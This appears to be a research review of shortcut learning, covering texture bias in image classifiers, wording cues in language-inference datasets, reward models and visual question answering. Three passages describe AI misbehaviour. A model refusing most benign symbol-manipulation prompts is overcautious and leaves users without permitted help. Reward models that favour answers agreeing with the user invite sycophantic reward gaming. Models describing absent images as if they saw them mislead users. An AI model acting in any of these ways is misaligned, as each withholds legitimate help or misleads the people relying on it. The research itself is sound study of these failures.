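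They then randomly altered the colours, sharpness and noise of the training pictures, which makes texture less dependable. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
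| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Stronger alterations | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The last two networks relied more on shape than on texture, and neither had been trained on stylised pictures. Network design mattered much less. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, left the shape bias about the same (20.2% against 23.2%).

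The networks also encoded much more information about shape than they used. Hermann and colleagues froze an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained a simple classifier to identify the shape or texture of conflict images from the output of its last convolutional layer. The classifier identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%, compared with about 6% for guessing. But AlexNet's own classifications matched the texture more often than the shape.

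### Removing one cue at a time

In 2025 the claim met a direct challenge. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three objections to the cue-conflict experiment:

- **The textures contain more than texture.** They also carry colour, contours and parts of outlines. A network that answers "chair" for a boat covered in chair texture may have recognised pieces of chairs.
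- **The texture fills the whole picture.** Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. Because CNNs add up evidence from all positions, they get more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category.
- **The icons may have prompted people to use shape.** Participants answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which could have led them to match outlines when they were unsure.

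Burgert and colleagues also argue that a preference between conflicting cues differs from reliance. A network might follow the more conspicuous cue when two disagree and still depend heavily on the other in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from a list of written category names instead of icons.

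| Share of accuracy kept | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, came closest to people. The two ResNet-50 rows again show that training can greatly change what a network relies on, even when its design stays the same.

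The 28% is strong evidence that the standard network did not use only texture. Shuffling leaves the inside of every square intact, so a network that relied on fur alone should have recognised a shuffled cat fairly well. The gap between 28% and 80% is harder to interpret, because the two treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while shuffling left only about 18% of the shape signal. A stronger filter would probably have reduced the network's accuracy more.

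Shuffling also creates sharp lines where the squares meet. As a control, the researchers pasted the lines from an 8-by-8 shuffle onto unshuffled pictures. The standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with real shuffling, so the lines account for much of the lost accuracy but not all of it.

Texture mattered more when the task required finer distinctions. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include many dog breeds, the average share of accuracy that models kept fell to 62% when texture was reduced and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Disrupting local shape lowered accuracy more than reducing texture did in 88% of the classes.

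The features that networks relied on also varied with the subject of the images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A field or a residential area may have no typical outline from above, so its texture is plausibly the core feature.

### What the ratio hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both designs. Their simplest objection concerns the formula for shape bias. Suppose one network identifies the shape in 8% of conflict images and the texture in 2%, while another identifies them in 80% and 20%:

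$$\frac{8}{8+2} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.8$$

Two networks can both have a shape bias of 80% even if the weaker one recognises neither the shape nor the texture in nine images out of ten. The ratio can also rise when a network gets worse at using texture but no better at using shape.

To measure the cues separately, Kim and colleagues built a new collection of 6,000 images called REFINED-BIAS. For ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, the pictures show only white contours on black. For ten classes with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, they show rearranged patches from inside the object. The network ranks all its possible labels, and its sensitivity to a cue is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct label:

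$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label in first place counts as 1, in second place as 1/2 and in hundredth place as 1/100. The comparison with the older measure is revealing:

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Stylised and ordinary pictures, then ordinary pictures again | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
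| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| One modern training recipe | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Adversarial training more than tripled the shape bias but reduced sensitivity to both shape and texture. The modern recipe barely changed the shape bias but increased sensitivity to both cues.

The second row bears on the original argument that more shape bias improves accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues had found that this training sequence raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 76.7% and improved object detection on another dataset. But the resulting network had about the same shape bias as the standard one, so a lasting preference for shape on cue-conflict images does not explain its higher accuracy.

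The shapes in the images are also easier to identify than the textures. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both cues in the original conflict images, people got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Hermann and colleagues had earlier noted that, in the original data, people told to name the texture succeeded in 14.2% of cases. People may therefore have favored shape partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

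Restricting the answers to 16 categories also distorts the results. If a network's best guess for a cat image is "rabbit" and its next is "cat", removing "rabbit" turns a wrong answer into a right one. With all labels available, the CNNs in the study identified the shape in only 4% of conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, these figures rose to 20% and 30%.

Kim and colleagues' criticism of cue suppression is less convincing. They argue that Burgert and colleagues did not fully account for fine texture, which is fair, since the filter leaves about half of it. They also object that the method still depends on ratios, but Burgert and colleagues report a separate result for each cue and the accuracy on unaltered pictures, so readers can tell a weak network from a strong one. Finally, Kim and colleagues compared networks trained in ways that should encourage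 the use of shape. REFINED-BIAS detected the expected shift, but cue suppression did not do so consistently. This comparison is a reasonable check only if the training had the expected effect.

REFINED-BIAS tests whether a network can recognise an hourglass from its contours and a strawberry from its surface. This shows which cues the network can use, but not which it relies on when a photograph of a cat contains both. When the researchers tried classes without such distinctive shapes or textures, the expected shift towards shape was no longer statistically significant.

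### What survives of "texture bias"

When shape and texture conflict in a stylised picture, a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training usually classifies it by texture, and later studies have closely reproduced the original figure. CNN design does not explain this preference, because training on stylised pictures or making ordinary changes to training can reverse it. These networks also rely on shape, and their performance drops sharply when it is disrupted.

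All of these experiments better fit the narrower claim that standard ImageNet training makes networks depend on small local patterns much more than people do. Some of the remaining disagreement is about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would call the contours of each bottle local shape, so a network that recognises the bottles could be described as using either texture or local shape.

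Whether relying on texture is a shortcut depends on the task. Fur is part of a cat, unlike the grass behind a cow, so it isn't obviously a spurious feature. But a rule based on fur fails on a drawing that a person would recognise, and the standard network in Hermann and colleagues' study classified only 22.4% of sketches correctly.

### Backgrounds

A background is easier to call spurious, because changing it does not change the object. According to Hermann and colleagues, earlier work had found that CNNs were far better than people at classifying ImageNet pictures with the object removed. Backgrounds therefore carry information about the label that networks can learn, but this result doesn't show how much a network uses the background when the object is visible.

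In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They took ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them. Networks classified backgrounds alone well above chance. They were also less accurate when an object appeared on a background from a random class than on one from another picture of its own class. Both kinds of picture were made by cutting and pasting, so they have similar editing artefacts, and the difference in accuracy measures reliance on the background.

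For most objects, the researchers could also find a background that made a network give the wrong answer. Because they searched for the most harmful background, this worst-case result is weak evidence of how often errors occur in ordinary use. More accurate networks tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, so greater accuracy on ImageNet had not come simply from relying more on backgrounds.

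Some objects in image datasets still tend to appear with a particular incidental feature. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) cites freight cars in ImageNet, which often have graffiti on their sides, and cardboard boxes in LAION, which often appear with watermarks. LAION is a very large collection of captioned web images. Networks trained on these datasets can predict the object from the graffiti or the watermark alone. A person could notice either pattern by looking through enough pictures, but some predictive patterns are invisible even to someone who knows where to look.

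### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the tiny adversarial changes that can fool a network often contain patterns that really predict the class. Another explanation is that the network has learned a faulty rule that happens to react to meaningless noise.

They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $f$ that averages zero over the data, this means

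$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0$$

The feature is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an attacker makes the most harmful small change to every picture. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but fails this test.

A network can classify images accurately using a feature that people can't see. Suppose that cat pictures are brighter than dog pictures by 0.02 at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that each pixel also has independent random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. Nobody could see the difference in a single pixel. But the average of 10,000 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.003, so a network could use it to tell cats from dogs more than 99.9% of the time. If an attacker darkened every pixel of a cat picture by 0.02, that network would classify it as a dog, but a person would see no change.

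The main experiment tested whether real networks use features of this kind:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on photographs.
2. They made tiny changes to each training picture until that network assigned it to a different class. A picture of a dog might now count as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered picture with the new class. To a person, the collection seemed to consist of clear pictures with wrong labels.
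4. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified those photographs well above chance. It had learned something about real cats from pictures that looked like dogs, and the only information about cats in those pictures was in the invisible changes.

In one version, the new labels were random, so the visible animal gave no information about them. In another, each class received the label of one particular other class. Relying on the visible animal would then have given wrong answers on the test photographs, but the network still did better than chance. This result makes it hard to argue that visible features had leaked into the labels.

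The experiment shows that some adversarial changes, though not necessarily all, carry real information about the class. An attack could also exploit a quirk of one network's training from which another network would learn nothing.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a network isn't making an error when it uses predictive patterns that people can't see, because its training rewards accuracy and these patterns provide it. The opposing view is that such patterns are shortcuts, because nobody who asks for a cat detector is asking for a detector of faint patterns. The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Every shortcut predicts the label on data like the training data, so showing that a feature is predictive doesn't settle whether it is a shortcut.

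A rule is a shortcut if it fails under changes that the intended rule would survive. A person still recognizes a cat after a tiny adversarial change to the image, but a rule based on a non-robust feature fails, so by this standard the feature is a shortcut. A pattern is not a shortcut just because people can't see it. For example, a real sign of disease that no doctor has noticed would not be a shortcut if it still predicted the disease across hospitals.

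### Traces of the camera

Cameras and image-processing software leave faint patterns in images. JPEG compression, for example, discards detail in a way that depends on its settings, and lenses and sensors also affect the pixels. Stojnić and colleagues investigated why vision encoders, networks that convert images into lists of numbers for other programs to use, are sensitive to these traces.

Their explanation is that people photograph and process different subjects differently. In LAION, a collection of captioned pictures, those about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those about plots of land. In ImageNet, the association between class and JPEG settings is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0.067 in the larger version with about 21,000 classes, and encoders trained on that version were consistently more sensitive to the traces. The two versions also differ in other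 ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the stronger association caused the greater sensitivity.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They recompressed the training pictures, using the class's setting for a chosen proportion and a random setting for the rest, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As the proportion rose, accuracy rose on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training pictures but eventually fell on the original test pictures, so testing only on the compressed pictures would have made the network that was least accurate on the originals look the most accurate.

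To measure reliance separately from encoding, Stojnić and colleagues classified each test picture by its nearest neighbours, the labelled pictures that the encoder represents as most similar. In one condition, only pictures of the correct class had the same compression as the test picture. In the other, only pictures of other classes did. An encoder that ignored compression would do equally well in both. The gap between the two accuracies grew as the link between class and compression in the training data strengthened.

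Networks trained with the JPEG shortcut also became better at encoding resizing and the make of the camera, although the experiment had not linked either to the classes. They seem to have learned to attend to fine pixel patterns in general. The researchers also compared three subsets of LAION, each with 6.4 million real photographs, that differed in how strongly camera settings predicted the topic of the caption. The stronger link again interfered more with recognition.

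Training with colour changes, blur and greyscale pictures greatly reduced the sensitivity and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Hermann and colleagues had seen a similar gain from colour distortion and blur, and had linked it to greater use of shape. But these alterations weaken both texture and camera traces, so the gain on sketches can't be credited to shape alone.

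A correction after training also worked. Stojnić and colleagues added a single linear layer to trained encoders and trained it to hide the JPEG settings while changing the representation as little as possible. This also reduced sensitivity to traces it had not targeted, and ordinary recognition stayed the same or improved slightly. Accuracy on sketches and other unusual pictures often rose, mainly for the most sensitive encoders, but sometimes fell for less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

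Removing the traces is not always desirable. The networks trained with strong JPEG shortcuts were better than the ordinary ResNet-50 at telling photographs from AI-generated pictures, a task where fine pixel patterns are part of the evidence.

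## Wording cues in language models, 2018 to 2026

Text datasets, like photographs, contain traces of how people made them. Some of the clearest examples come from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Most datasets for this task label the hypothesis an entailment if it must be true given the premise, a contradiction if it can't be true, and neutral if it could be either true or false.

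To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI, or MNLI, extended the method to fiction, letters and telephone speech. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, nobody can judge whether a hypothesis follows from it, so the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label.

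| | Most common label | Classifier that sees only the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The workers had used easy ways to write sentences for each label. To contradict a caption they often added a negation, so "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction. For entailments they replaced details with more general words, and for neutral hypotheses they often added a reason or purpose, which made those sentences longer. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which included an example that described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors". Both "animals" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

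Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone, without the premise. On six of ten datasets, the classifiers were more accurate than always choosing the most common label. Their accuracy on SNLI was 69.0%. On a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, it was 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system, which used both sentences.

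These results show that the hypotheses contain cues, but a model given both the premise and the hypothesis might not use them. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model relied on the cues, although the hard items may also be harder for other reasons. Its score on the hard items, where the cues mislead, suggests that it often used the premise too.

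Deleting the easy items from the training data doesn't solve the problem. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

### Word overlap

A model can also take a shortcut that uses both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models label a pair as entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This rule would wrongly predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". In MNLI's training data, the rule is correct for 2,158 of the 2,419 pairs it applies to, or 89%.

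McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, and each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs. They trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on MNLI and then tested it on HANS. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test set.

| Rule: the premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Example where the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
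|---|---|---|---|
| made of words in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| a complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would score 50%, since there are two possible answers. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

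McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. Earlier work had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. Yet it scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the two, so it apparently encoded the distinction without using it for inference. When the researchers added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100% in all six categories, though it did not always generalise to sentence types they had held back.

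BERT-style models trained on MNLI in the ordinary way still learn to treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that one such model scored 52.4% on HANS overall, but 9.5% on the pairs where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailments, although only half are.

### The word "not"

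In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found an even more complete failure. Each item in their task has a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, one of which connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

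BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77%, close to the 80% average for people without training. But "not" appeared in exactly one of the two assumptions in 64% of items, and the assumption containing it was correct in 61% of those items. Someone who followed this cue and guessed on the rest would score only about 57%, so BERT must have used other cues too. When Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the two assumptions, BERT's best run still scored 71%.

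Niven and Kao then balanced the cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated and the right answer switched. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right assumption is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each assumption is now right once and wrong once, so any rule that uses only the assumptions scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the balanced test and never exceeded 53%. They concluded that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is fair for this model after training on 1,210 arguments, but the result doesn't show what it could have learned from more or better data.

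Current language models can judge inferences without such cues. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight of them on 148 new items whose writers had been told to avoid the best-known cues (*Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, 2026). The models got 93% to 98% right. The items were fairly easy, since the researchers kept only those on which the human labels matched the intended answer. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is harder because its annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models (*Lost in Inference*, 2024). The best score on ANLI was 77.9%, by Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight that reasoned before answering.

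### Syntactic templates

The grammar of a sentence can be a cue even when its words are not. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, sequences of parts of speech that occur often in a body of text. For example, "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If geography questions usually have this form, a model could learn to give a geographical answer to anything that has it.

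To test this, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 sentences about pairs of names from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. A sentence about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording neutral so that only the grammatical pattern, not a phrase like "is located in", would indicate the kind of fact.

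They then tested the models on five versions of each template. They also borrowed templates from other domains, for example using the genre template for Paris and France. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy. Its examples are simple illustrative questions from the paper.

| Version | Illustration | Own template | Another domain's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording from training | Where is Paris located? | 0.92 | 0.51 |
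| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.51 shows that the model had come to depend on the template. Size did not help, since the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 0.94 to 0.40. Some wrong answers fitted the kind of fact the borrowed template usually expressed.

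In the paper's most striking example, a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same grammatical pattern as the original. This was not typical, since the 7-billion-parameter model gave the right answer only 22% of the time with random words. The result for antonyms is stronger evidence that grammar can outweigh meaning, although some of the antonym sentences are hard to interpret. For example, one version of the country template has the place "lack a superficial detachment" from its country, which is close to a double negative.

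The experiment also made the shortcut unusually useful. Because the wording was neutral, the template was almost the only sign of which fact a sentence was about, so a model that used it was learning a real pattern in the data. The result shows that language models can learn to associate grammar with a subject, but not how often ordinary training has this effect.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models for the effect, using prompts from FlanV2, a public collection of training instructions. In judging the sentiment of social media posts, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on prompts with synonyms was 0.85 for in-domain templates and 0.48 for cross-domain ones. GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 for both, but with antonyms it fell from 0.67 to 0.22. On an inference task, its scores hardly changed with any version of the prompts, which the researchers interpret as memorisation.

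This evidence is much weaker. Only OLMo-2-7B is known to have been trained on these data, and Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. Another problem is that they counted a template as in-domain for an item if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain if the model failed. A synonym of a wording that worked is more likely to work than a synonym of one that failed, so a model that was merely sensitive to phrasing would also show a drop. They did not test any reasoning models.

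### Irrelevant clauses and reworded problems

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues studied the question in mathematics with GSM-Symbolic. They turned school word problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. In some problems they also inserted a clause that didn't affect the answer. For example, a problem about how many apples someone picked might mention that five were small. Qu and Gomes recount in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) that such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and that Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

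Qu and Gomes examined how one model of that period, Llama-3.3-70B, solves word problems. It seems to work in stages: it first discards details of the story, then chooses the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates. An irrelevant clause in the problem disrupted the choice of operations. The researchers identified a small set of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, some of which pushed towards the wrong operations and some against them. Strengthening the second group corrected about half of the failures. This suggests that the model had a procedure for solving the problem, contrary to the view that it had none, and that the irrelevant clause could disrupt it.

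Changing names and numbers now makes little difference to strong models. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, lost 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic. Paraphrasing harder problems has a slightly larger effect. *Magenta* (2026) reports that rewording the problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, lowered the score of K2-Horizon-375B from 90.0% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. A much smaller model in the same family fell from 80% to 70%. Each model solved every problem in both versions when combined with a system that checks proofs in the formal language Lean.

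Frontier models can also cope with text that is hard for people to read. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to competition problems, such as writing the text vertically in a winding line. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Models with downloadable weights were more fragile.

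Irrelevant material is still a problem when it resembles the material a model is supposed to use. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models with added text, which was either unrelated documents, unrelated chats or misleading text written to resemble the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) scored 87.7% on AIME 2025 without additions and between 81% and 83% with them. On questions that required combining several documents, however, the misleading text lowered its score from 84% to 33%. Those questions were harder than ignoring an irrelevant remark because the model had to work out which documents to trust.

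Irrelevant details still reduce small models' accuracy, even in school mathematics. *DAGGER* (2026) added such details to problems in Bangla. Small reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, and an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. The most harmful details were quantities that belonged to someone or something related to the subject of the problem.

### Surface cues in reward models

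Many developers train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would like them. If the reward model relies on a surface cue, the language model can raise its score by producing that cue. Agreement with the user is an obvious candidate, and so is length, because good answers are often thorough.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured both in five reward models. To test the effect of length, they used school mathematics problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer nearly three times as long. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would rank the short and long correct answers above the wrong one equally often. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, had the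 opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

To measure agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model ranked the correct answer first, so ignorance couldn't explain later errors. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the reward models preferred that wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used a different method and found that, on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, public reward models gave responses that agreed with the user a higher average score than responses that corrected the user.

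Length and agreement also differ inside the models. Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by removing a single direction from a model's internal activations. When they tried the same method on agreement, the models also became less likely to agree with users who were right. Agreement is partly a core feature, since a correct answer should agree with a user who is right.

### Shortcut, memorisation or sensitivity to phrasing

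A model that does well on a familiar benchmark may have seen the items during training, and one that fails after a change of wording may be inconsistent. Both problems differ from shortcut learning but can produce similar scores.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate memorisation from shortcuts by removing all the nouns from inference items. To compare models of different ability, they calculated how much of the performance above chance remained:

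$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on a task with three labels, $R$ is about 65. Models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7 kept similar shares on both, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though the researchers tested it on only 400 items per task.

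The evidence doesn't favour the explanation that models might recognise MNLI items even without the nouns because the dataset is old and widely copied. The researchers searched a public collection of training text used for an earlier version of one of their models. They found about 70% of the premises from ANLI's first two rounds but only 21% of MNLI's. Items whose premises appeared there were no more robust than the others.

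Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a more direct test with new items. They had other language models write hypotheses for sentences published after 1 September 2026, so none of the tested models could have memorised the items. Some hypotheses were in the style of MNLI and some avoided its known cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, the models kept 50% to 75% of their performance on the MNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the cue-free ones. When they left only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", the order reversed, with the models keeping 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the cue-free ones. A shortcut based on those small words would produce both results. However, the two sets also differed in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses, and some models may still have memorised parts of MNLI itself.

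Prior knowledge can look like a shortcut too. On yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages that contained the evidence, probably because they had already learned the answers. That is a problem when the questions are meant to test reading, though not for a user who only wants the right answer.

A model that is sensitive to phrasing tends to change its answers in both directions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of 500 mathematics problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average when they were reworded. It solved every paraphrase for 87.2% of the problems, but it also solved at least one paraphrase for nearly half of the problems it had originally missed. Losses outnumbered gains, perhaps because some paraphrases were less clear. A shortcut should instead push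 answers in the direction of its cue. On HANS, BERT's mistakes were almost all false entailments, while crowd workers made mistakes about equally often in both directions.

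## Answering questions about images without seeing them, 2017 to 2026

Questions about pictures contain cues to their answers, much like those in the inference datasets. In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question, such as "What sport is this?", and gives a short answer. The VQA dataset, one of the most widely used early collections, has about 204,000 photographs and 614,000 questions. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) reported that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of its questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time. The people who wrote the questions could see the photographs, so they asked about a clock tower, for example, only when there was one.

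### Balanced pairs and changed answer frequencies

Goyal and colleagues balanced the dataset one question at a time, because making every answer equally common overall would still let a model link particular question openings to particular answers. They showed crowd workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original. The workers picked a photograph for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that uses only the question gives the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

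| Accuracy | Trained and tested on original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that sees only the question | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

On the original data, MCB scored only 12 points higher than a model that was not given the photograph. Most of MCB's recovery after retraining came from the extra data, since the balanced training set was about twice as large as the original. When trained on a balanced set of the original size, MCB reached 56.1%.

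The question-only model still scored 43% because the balancing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that the training and test data also still had similar answer frequencies, so a model could score higher by learning which answers were common.

Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the data to make those frequencies misleading. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. If the "What color is" questions with the answer "white" went into training, none of them appeared in the test. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". In the version made from the balanced data, accuracy fell sharply:

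| | Ordinary split | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each opening | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Model that sees only the question | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| SAN, a widely used VQA model | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% |

These drops show that the models relied on answer frequencies, but they overstate how far the models ignored the photographs. VQA-CP penalises any use of the old frequencies, even by a model that sensibly combines unclear visual evidence with what was usually true. MCB's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 77.9% to 41.0%, worse than random guessing. Overall, though, MCB still scored more than twice as well as the question-only model, so it was also using the photographs.

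### Descriptions of absent images

Modern vision-language models, which process images and text together, can write a detailed description of an image they were never given. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates, and sent them to models without any images. A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

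The details were specific and inconsistent. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to material it has been given.

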